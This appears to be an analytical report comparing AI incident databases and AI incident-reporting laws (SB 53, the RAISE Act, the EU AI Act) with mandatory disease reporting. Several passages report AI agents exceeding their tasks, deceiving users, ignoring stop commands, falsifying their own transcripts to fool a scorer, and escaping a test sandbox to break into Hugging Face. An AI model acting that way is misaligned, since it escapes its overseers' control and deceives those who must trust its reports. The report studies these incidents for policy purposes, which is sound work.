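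### Why a count is not a rate

Even a database with no duplicates and a perfect definition could not show by itself whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is reported

In a hypothetical example, use of a chatbot doubles in a year, harm per use falls by a third, and growing interest from journalists raises the chance of a report by half.

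| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million conversations | 30 | 20 | × 2/3 |
| Total harms | 300 | 400 | × 4/3 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 15% | × 3/2 |
| Reports | 30 | 60 | × 2 |

Reports double even though each conversation has become safer and total harm has risen by only a third. Someone who saw only the last row could not tell this apart from a chatbot that had become twice as dangerous while its use and press coverage stayed the same.

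The chance of a report is particularly hard to estimate because it depends on six steps, which Mengesha and colleagues list. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The report must then be picked up for the database and judged to be in scope. If 70% of harms passed each step, only about 12% would reach the database (0.7⁶). Harm from a chatbot that shocks an American user is much more likely to be included than harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises some neighbourhoods unnoticed in a country where few journalists write in English.

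The editors' choices about where to search also affect which incidents a database contains. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them, about a tenth, concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos had prompted the editors to deliberately search the local press for earlier incidents. This was good case finding, and it preserved incidents that the international press had mostly ignored, but on a chart the resulting increase could look like an outbreak.

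The OECD notes on its monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure adjusts for growth in AI journalism but not in AI use, so it cannot show whether AI has become safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* takes a more defensible approach by presenting its findings as patterns in media coverage.

### Six phases borrowed from epidemic surveillance

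Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for these problems in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not count infections accurately, but they could often tell whether the epidemic was growing, at its peak or declining, and act accordingly. They propose six similar phases for each type of AI incident, including "endemic", in which a harm persists at a steady level.

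| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone undetected |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents happen occasionally, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is high and steady, and safeguards have not brought it down |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
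| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

Before assigning a phase, the researchers try to correct the incident counts in three ways. First, they use a model to estimate how many incidents are missing, because reporting delays make recent months look too quiet. If half of all incidents come to light within two months, ten known incidents from two months ago suggest a true figure of about 20. Second, they divide the number of incidents by a measure of AI use. Third, they use Google search data to estimate how much of a rise is due to public attention.

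They tested the method on self-driving cars because California has records to check it against. Companies that test such cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days, whether or not journalists cover it, and must report each year how many miles the cars drove.

The AI Incident Database contained 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 reports. The mean delay before a report was 170 days, but the delay model implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports must account for most of the average. An investigator could learn of a typical crash within weeks but of some others only after years.

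The researchers then assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the database and once from California's collision reports. The two agreed in only 15.3% of months. To judge such a figure, statisticians ask how much agreement chance alone would produce. Two doctors who each call 90% of X-rays normal would agree on 82% of them even if they never looked at the pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

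kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the self-driving cars, chance agreement was 9.7%:

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

The phases matched in 13 of 85 months, when about 8 matches would be expected by chance. Knowing which phase the database suggested was almost no help in guessing which one the collision reports suggested. (The study gives a total of 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

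The test was somewhat harsher than it needed to be. In 46 of the months the database had no incidents, so the rules assigned "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appeared in the California series, and those months could not match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched. That is a third, which is better than chance but still poor. The database also included a few crashes outside California, which the state's reports could not cover. Neither point makes the method reliable, since an investigator who relied on the database would have had the same empty months.

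The phase rules worked poorly with so few incidents. They put no month in either of the two rare phases, even though the database averaged only one incident every seven weeks. They also classified self-driving cars as in rapid expansion in February 2025. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to more cars on the road, but they define that phase as one in which incidents grow faster than use. The mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so the rules used raw incident counts outside that period. Within it, incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline could easily have been due to chance.

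### What expert judgement added

Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports instead of only counting them. They set aside the Tesla crashes, because a human driver was supposed to be supervising, and assumed that companies would rarely make their cars more dangerous. If so, the number of incidents should depend mainly on how far the cars drove. They found three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and the crash in October 2023 that led Cruise to leave the market.

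The last two roughly match shifts in the official collision series in December 2021 and August 2023. A statistical search of the database alone had missed both. The match is encouraging but not a fair test of expert judgement, because the people who read the reports also had the California data. A better test would give the reports to several specialists who had never seen the official figures and compare their answers. As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the readers identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

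Their second case, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), has no official record to compare with. The database had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the number of "stars" that programmers gave eight free tools on GitHub, counting older stars for less. When they adjusted for estimated use and for Google searches, the signal rose in March 2022 and stayed high through September 2025, while the raw count did not surge until 2023.

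The rise appeared under every setting the researchers tried, so it is probably a real feature of the data. It is less clear what the rise measures, because stars show what interests programmers, and a tool with few stars could still produce millions of fakes. The choice of phase also depended on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes after March 2022 counted as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues labelled them unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had broadly reduced the risk.

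Deepfakes also show that recognising a problem is of limited use if nobody can act on it. Uber suspended its self-driving tests at once after one of its cars killed a person in 2018, but no company can recall a free deepfake tool that thousands of people have already copied. Most frontier models run under a company's control, so the company can withdraw a version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. If anyone can download a model, its developer can't recall the copies people already have.

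Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage misses minor events, that different analysts could draw the boundaries between phases differently, and that nobody has validated the six phases beyond these two cases. They suggest that fewer phases might work better. They also describe how quickly people can mistake an impression for a measurement. For example, early in 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud a default business model, and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

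### Comparing one year with the next

Mengesha and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the phase study, propose a less ambitious method. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then uses whatever sources exist to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and gives the type of harm one of four labels.

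| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak, the answer is "unclassifiable". This is useful because a government can use it to see which data it needs to collect. In the paper's examples, both cyberattacks and deepfake scams are unclassifiable.

Their main example is American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%, so the label is "mitigating", even though the number of bad responses grew by two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, they give this label a probability of 59%, compared with 10%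 for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable".

The method is sound, but its answer to this question depends almost entirely on what OpenAI has reported about itself. The researchers applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning to both years and to every company's chatbot. The estimated fall in bad responses comes from OpenAI's own grading of its models on difficult conversations. If OpenAI graded too generously, or if other chatbots improved less, the label could be wrong. The two incident databases contributed only a minimum number of cases, which was far too low to affect the result.

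### METR's 44 incidents and reports from users

News-based databases contain little about what happens inside AI companies. METR learned more in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission and avoid being shut down.

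For that report METR collected 44 incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* attributes 18 of them to METR's tests of models the companies had shared and 24 to public documents. Companies supplied only the other two, in confidence and anonymously.

METR scored each of the 44 incidents for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. That conclusion partly reflects how METR found them, since an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to be included. In July, OpenAI's agents did falsify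 parts of their own transcripts.

The list is no better than a news database for calculating rates. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating, and included only those it considered most interesting. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from documents that Anthropic had published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave more, because a company that published nothing would have contributed no public incidents.

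METR's list is more useful for studying how agents misbehave, because for its own 18 incidents, METR could read what the agent wrote and did, while an editor at the AI Incident Database usually has only a journalist's account. Many of the list's 44 incidents would not qualify for that database anyway, because nobody outside the test suffered any consequences. News coverage misses misbehaviour that companies do not disclose, and METR's list leaves out ordinary users' experiences unless a company has written about them.

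METR's access also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove its own confidential information. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither central to its assessment nor solidly defensible. It cannot rule out much more serious incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

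Users' online complaints could fill some of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents. But users tend to post what is funny or shocking, one popular complaint can prompt many others, and a screenshot is easy to fake. Atherton and McGregor's guide accepts a first-hand post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. It advises against untraceable screenshots. Systematic monitoring of such posts could pick up a new kind of failure within days, but an investigator would still need the full conversation from the user or the company to confirm it.

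### Starting an investigation from a database

Incident databases are most valuable to investigators as a source of earlier cases. When Legionnaires' disease struck a convention at a Philadelphia hotel in 1976, nobody in the city knew that it had struck another convention there two years earlier. Someone investigating an AI agent that ignores orders to stop can find an earlier case in the AI Incident Database, in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails in February 2026 despite repeated commands to stop. Through the entry, the investigator can find the original reports and then people to interview.

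A single entry can also raise or weaken a suspicion. One entry describes a California man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. The database dates the incident to March 28, 2025, several weeks before OpenAI's sycophantic update. If the date is right, the update cannot have caused this case, and an investigator would have reason to check earlier versions of the model too.

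The entry would fill only a few columns of a line list. It gives a date, a product and an alleged harm, but not the man's medical history, the text of his conversations or the exact version of the model that replied. It cannot show how many other people used the same version and stayed well, so investigators have no denominator or comparison group.

AI incident databases cannot include incidents that have not been made public. Anthropic did not disclose Claude's January break-in until September, so until then journalists could not report it for editors to enter. Even after an incident is public, the editors cannot make a company hand over its logs or say how many people were exposed.

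## How mandatory disease reporting works

The law requires doctors and laboratories to report certain illnesses, known as notifiable diseases, to health departments. Health departments therefore do not have to wait for news coverage to learn of an outbreak.

Suppose a doctor in New York City treats a patient for pneumonia and a laboratory confirms that it is Legionnaires' disease. The NYC Health Department's *Reportable Diseases and Conditions*, an article of the city's health code, requires the doctor and the laboratory each to report the case to the city within 24 hours. Dentists, nurse practitioners and the heads of hospitals have the same duty. If no clinician is involved, the head of the household or the person in charge of a school, shelter or hotel must report the case.

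City staff can then contact the patient and check whether other recent patients had been to the same places. Health departments also send confirmed cases to CDC, with the patients' identities removed. CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* calls this case notification and distinguishes it from case reporting, which is mandatory. Notification is voluntary, because only state and local law requires anyone to report a disease. CDC may be the first to see that cases are rising in several states at once, but it needs the states' help to find the patients.

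### Deciding what to report, and how fast

Each state decides which diseases its doctors must report, so the lists differ. Some states do not require reports of coccidioidomycosis, a fungal lung infection, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*. Reporting lists can also include injuries and poisonings. New York City's list includes drownings, carbon monoxide poisoning and children's falls from apartment building windows.

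The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), an association of public health officials, maintains a national list of notifiable diseases with CDC and agrees on the standard case definitions. CSTE's *2020 Interim Position Statement Process* (2020) describes the procedure. A member drafts a proposal at least 13 weeks before the annual meeting in June, specialists review it, and each state and territory casts one vote. In an emergency, CSTE's board can approve a definition alone, but the definition lapses unless the members ratify it at their next meeting.

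CDC told health departments at the time that the board had used this route for COVID-19 on April 5, 2020, when the United States already had more than 300,000 confirmed cases. States had been sending CDC reports since January, so the agency had some information despite the delay, but for weeks states had no agreed national standard for counting cases.

The deadline for a report depends on the disease and on who is reporting. The table compares the rules for doctors in New York City and California with the national schedule that CDC (2026) publishes for health departments. The California rules come from *Reportable Diseases and Conditions*, a list from the California Department of Public Health (CDPH).

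| Disease | Doctor in New York City | Doctor in California | Health department to CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism from food | Immediately, on suspicion | Immediately, on suspicion | Within 4 hours, before anyone has classified the case |
| Measles | Immediately, on suspicion | Immediately, on suspicion | Within 24 hours, once confirmed |
| Legionnaires' disease | Within 24 hours of a confirmed diagnosis | Within one working day, on suspicion | In the next routine transmission, once confirmed |
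| Lyme disease | Within 24 hours of a confirmed diagnosis | Within seven days, on suspicion | In the next routine transmission, if confirmed or probable |

Deadlines are shortest where a few hours can change the outcome. When food causes botulism, a poisoning that can paralyse the breathing muscles, other people may be about to eat from the same batch. Measles spreads quickly, and vaccination can protect recently exposed people only if they get it within about three days. Lyme disease comes from tick bites and does not pass between people, so a report that arrives a week later is nearly as useful.

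Circumstances can also change the deadline. Health departments have 4 hours to tell CDC about a case of anthrax if nobody knows where the patient caught it, but 24 hours if the infection occurred naturally or at work and is responding to treatment.

Laboratory confirmation can take days, so for the most urgent diseases a suspected case is enough to require a report. Officials accept that many of these reports will be false alarms. The rule for telling CDC about measles can require more evidence because the local department, which has to trace contacts, already has the report of the suspected case.

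### Reporting a disease that has no name

Because a list of diseases cannot include an illness that nobody has seen before, New York City also requires an immediate report of any outbreak or suspected outbreak that affects three or more people and may endanger public health, even if its cause is unknown. The same clause covers an unusual form of a known disease in a single patient, and any new or unexplained syndrome that could be communicable. California doctors must immediately report by telephone any unusual disease and any outbreak, even of a disease that is not on the state's list.

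CDPH's *Reportable Disease Changes* (2024), a draft of revised regulations, defines an unusual disease as one that a clinician has reason to think an infectious agent or microbial toxin could have caused. Under that definition, a doctor who treated one teenager with a vaping injury in 2019 and suspected a chemical would not have had to report the case. But several such patients would have counted as an outbreak, whatever the cause.

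New York's threshold of three cases has a similar gap. The nurse who called CDC in 1976 knew of only two patients with severe pneumonia, though one of them might have qualified as an unusual form of a known disease. A psychiatrist in New York who saw three patients with delusions after heavy chatbot use would arguably have to report them, because the clause covers any dangerous syndrome of unknown cause. But three such patients are more likely to go to three different hospitals, where each doctor would see only one person with psychosis.

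The city can also use syndromic surveillance, which means requiring hospitals to send it a daily record of every emergency visit, with the patient's age, postcode and main complaint, so that it can find clusters no single doctor can see. This depends on staff recording the relevant detail, so it would probably miss the chatbot patients too unless hospitals began asking about chatbots.

### What officials can do with a report

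A report is useful mainly because someone has the duty and the means to follow it up. The California Code of Regulations' *Investigation of a Reported Case, Unusual Disease, or Outbreak of Disease* requires the local health officer to take "whatever steps deemed necessary" to investigate and control a reported disease. If the patient probably caught it outside the officer's area, and the source matters, the officer must inform the state or the health officer for the area where the patient probably caught it.

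New York City's code is more specific. It lets the health department collect samples from patients and buildings, obtain specimens from laboratories, and look for further cases. When the department considers it necessary to protect the public, it can also require anyone who keeps health-related electronic records to hand over what it reasonably needs, including treatment records and the names of a patient's contacts. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents could not require the company to hand over its transcripts.

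The city probably could not use this power to obtain a patient's conversations with a chatbot, though this appears to be untested. The department would first need a reportable condition to investigate, and the company could argue that its logs are not health-related records.

In exchange for these powers, the city must keep what it learns confidential. Nobody can compel it to disclose its case reports, and the protection also covers the person or institution that made the report. The city can publish statistics only if nobody could reasonably identify a patient from them. Without such rules, people would have more reason to avoid testing or lie to investigators, as some of the vaping patients did about using cannabis.

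Confidentiality can also prevent research. New York City already requires hospitals to report within 24 hours when they admit someone aged between 18 and 30 with a first episode of psychosis. These reports come close to listing the patients a case-control study of chatbots would need. But the city may use them only to offer the patient care, and must destroy them within 31 days. Researchers would need a change in the rules, or each patient's consent before the city destroys the report.

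### How many cases go unreported

Many doctors do not report cases despite the legal duty. *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies from 1970 to 1999 and found that the share of cases that reached a health department ranged from 9% to 99%. The average was 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases, and 49% for all other diseases.

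Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues found worse reporting in a later study, *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (2011), which compared diagnosis codes at eight large hospital systems with the state's records. For 49 of 53 diseases, fewer than half of the coded patients had been reported. The share was 45% for salmonella, 24% for Legionnaires' disease, 21% for meningococcal disease, which can kill within a day, and 3% for toxic shock syndrome. Diseases that a single laboratory test can confirm were reported more completely than those that require a doctor to match a list of symptoms.

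Some of these estimates are too low, because hospital codes are often wrong. The codes included nine patients with smallpox, a disease that no longer exists outside laboratories. For tuberculosis, only 29% of the coded patients whom the researchers checked in a separate study really had it. The state had reports for 100 of 1,439 coded patients, or 7%. If only 29% of the 1,439 were true cases, and all 100 reports were correct, completeness was about 24%:

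100 ÷ (1,439 × 0.29) ≈ 0.24

Errors of the same kind affected a study of meningococcal disease, one of the most urgent diseases on New York City's reporting list. Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss (2016), in *Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010*, found that the city had reports for 631 of 1,525 hospital patients coded with the disease, or 41%. They also reviewed charts from 2008 to 2010 and found no documentation of the disease in a third of them. If a third of all 1,525 patients were miscoded, and none of those was among the 631, completeness would be about 62%. Even on that generous assumption, the city would have received no reports for more than a third of the patients who had the disease.

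Automatic reporting from laboratories has made disease reporting much faster and more complete. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting* (Dixon, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined 9,034 cases, across seven diseases, that were known to the health department in Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis. Clinicians had reported 19% of the cases and laboratories 84%. The median delay was five days for clinicians' reports and one day for electronic laboratory reports.

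| Disease | Cases | Reported by clinicians | Reported by laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia | 2,605 | 44% | 70% |
| Salmonella | 246 | 30% | 84% |
| Hepatitis C | 1,137 | 11% | 88% |
| Syphilis | 445 | 6% | 72% |
| Hepatitis B | 3,718 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

The 19% figure understates how often clinicians reported most diseases. Hepatitis B accounts for two-fifths of the cases, and some of these may have been long-standing infections that doctors did not consider urgent. Excluding hepatitis B, clinicians reported about 32% of cases. But the study could include only cases the department knew about, so both groups' true reporting rates were lower.

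The gain from electronic reporting also varies by place. In Pittsburgh, *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* found that an electronic system captured 74% of cases and the older paper system 65%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

A health department that receives reports of a steady 20% of cases can still follow a trend, because reports will triple when cases triple. Small outbreaks are much harder to notice. Suppose five people fall ill and officials will investigate if they receive at least three reports. If each case has a 20% chance of being reported, they will receive three or more reports only about 6% of the time. If that chance is 84%, they will receive enough reports about 97% of the time.

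Clinicians can make up for two weaknesses of laboratory systems. *Cloud Computing for Infectious Disease Surveillance and Control* notes that laboratory reports often lack the symptoms needed to apply a case definition, so staff have to spend time tracking down details. Laboratory systems also cannot report a disease that has no test. For the first patients with Legionnaires' disease or a vaping injury, an automatic system would have had no positive result to send.

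### The international rules

Governments also have to report internationally. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, require their 197 parties, nearly all of them states, to notify WHO of any event that might become a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

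Annex 2 of the regulations helps officials decide which events qualify. According to the annex, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a country must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events of potential international concern, including those of unknown cause, officials ask four questions:

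1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The country has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notification. In the United States, CDC makes the assessment and an operations centre at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) informs WHO. After notifying WHO, a country must keep sending details, including case definitions, laboratory results and the number of deaths.

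Under the regulations, WHO can also collect news articles, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must reply within 24 hours and provide whatever information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

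On December 27, 2019, a hospital in Wuhan told local health officials about several patients with an unusual pneumonia. On December 30, the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice, which soon leaked online. The next day the commission announced 27 cases, seven of them severe, many linked to a seafood market.

Those facts were enough to require notification. The illness was serious and its cause was unknown, so the answer to each of the first two questions was yes. Officials did not need to know whether the illness spread between people or whether other countries would close their borders.

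Whether China met the 72-hour deadline depends on when the period began. It ended on December 30 if counted from the hospital's report, or January 2 if counted from the city's notice. The first 48 hours are for the national authorities' assessment, so days that a report spends with local officials may not count. After SARS, China had built a system for hospitals to report unexplained pneumonia directly to the national level, but in Wuhan the first warnings went through local officials.

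WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak without waiting for China to notify it. Its office in China found Wuhan's announcement on December 31, 2019, and its headquarters found a post about the outbreak on ProMED, a disease-alert service. WHO asked China for verification on January 1. China supplied information on January 3, after the 24-hour limit for replying, and WHO alerted other countries on January 5.

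The rules worked less well after that. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, and other countries needed the genome to develop tests. The regulations required China to share laboratory results promptly, but the genome was not public until a team led from Shanghai released it on January 11 without official permission. Unlike a city health department, WHO could ask for information but could not enter a laboratory or demand its records. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30.

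### Amendments and enforcement

Amendments to the International Health Regulations that countries agreed in 2024 took effect for most parties on September 19, 2025. The main addition is a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines this as an emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate its compliance. The 24-hour limits did not change, and countries rejected a proposal to let WHO issue a warning before an event became an emergency.

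Eleven countries rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had not yet approved the changes. The United States sent its rejection on July 18, 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). It had given notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO. The older rules still apply to countries that rejected only the amendments, so governments now have different obligations during the same outbreak.

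The 2024 amendments also set up a committee to improve compliance, but it can only advise and encourage. WHO cannot fine a government that hides an outbreak, and a government that reports one may suffer for it, which gives governments a reason to delay reporting. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus within days of identifying it. Britain, the United States and many other countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. The regulations allow countries to impose stricter measures than WHO advises, and the amendments only let WHO's director-general help the governments involved settle their differences.

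Doctors who fail to report face little pressure either. Failure to report is a misdemeanour in California, and a doctor who does not report a pesticide illness risks a civil penalty of $250. But prosecutors probably don't enforce such laws routinely, since completeness of reporting is as low as 20% in other states with similar duties. The Indiana figures suggest that making reporting automatic improves completeness more than threatening doctors with penalties.

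The federal government pays for much of this reporting and investigation. In March 2025, HHS cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments, although a court blocked the cuts in the states that sued. HHS also announced that CDC would lose about 2,400 staff. That July, CDC reduced from eight to two the number of germs that states had to track in FoodNet, a programme in which officials actively search for cases of food poisoning.

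The effect on investigations was immediate in Milwaukee, where officials had found dangerous levels of lead in several schools. They asked CDC to send specialists that spring, but it refused because HHS had just dismissed CDC's lead-poisoning team. HHS reinstated some of the staff in June.

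## What AI reporting laws require, tested on the Hugging Face attack

Doctors in New York City must immediately report a dangerous outbreak even if they do not know its cause, but AI developers have no equivalent duty. The reporting laws that apply to them mostly cover only incidents that involve a specified kind of serious harm. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the attack did not clearly qualify under any of these laws.

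OpenAI announced its role within days of finding the evidence, so the gap in the law did little damage in this case. The gap matters more when a company is slow to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public email inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

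### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

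1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
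3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three require actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its elements in July and found them all uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because an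 attack that injured no one is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording, which exempts only a test designed to elicit the deception itself.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had falsified their transcripts. This makes the case for deception much stronger, although the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not a person. The increase in catastrophic risk is still debatable. OpenAI's agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack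 and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as routes to catastrophe. But an official would also have to conclude that the attack showed a far larger disaster had become more likely.

Snow therefore gave the state's answer before some of the facts it depended on were public. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce such facts, so a law should not require a company to know them before it reports. Public health law avoids this problem for the most urgent diseases by requiring doctors to report cases they only suspect.

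Even if the law had applied, Cal OES would have learned little. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public would have learned less, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the agency is required to review only developers' reports.

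A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the count starts on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, the 15 days would have ended on August 4, two weeks after the company's own announcement.

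An earlier report could have been more useful. OpenAI had warnings in late May and on June 27. If SB 53 had covered such events, a report on the first warning would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack. A report on the second would have been due on July 12, when the attack was already under way. A 72-hour deadline would have moved that second report up to June 30. The agency's staff would still have had to recognise the danger, which OpenAI's own staff had not done.

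When Mission Local asked about these gaps, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

### The same definition in New York and Illinois

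New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Arnold and Llerena found that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so another attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in all three states. Developers will have 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but they still won't have to report an event if the definition excludes it.

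New York has also created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). DIGIT could interpret the fourth kind of incident more broadly than Cal OES did.

Matias and Zhang mainly object that the law selects models by the computing power used to train them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model usually cannot see what other people do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want businesses that deploy models to report as well, and the criteria to include how much autonomy an agent has and which tools it can use.

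### What the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most powerful models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell national authorities where appropriate.

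Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). Models already on the market have until August 2, 2027, to comply (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The attack on Hugging Face ended about three weeks before enforcement began, so any duty OpenAI had to report it could not yet be enforced.

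Lawyers disagree about whether the duty existed, in part because they dispute whether the attack caused a kind of harm the Act covers. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper (2025)). Breaking into servers and copying private code does not obviously fit any of these. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance is not binding.

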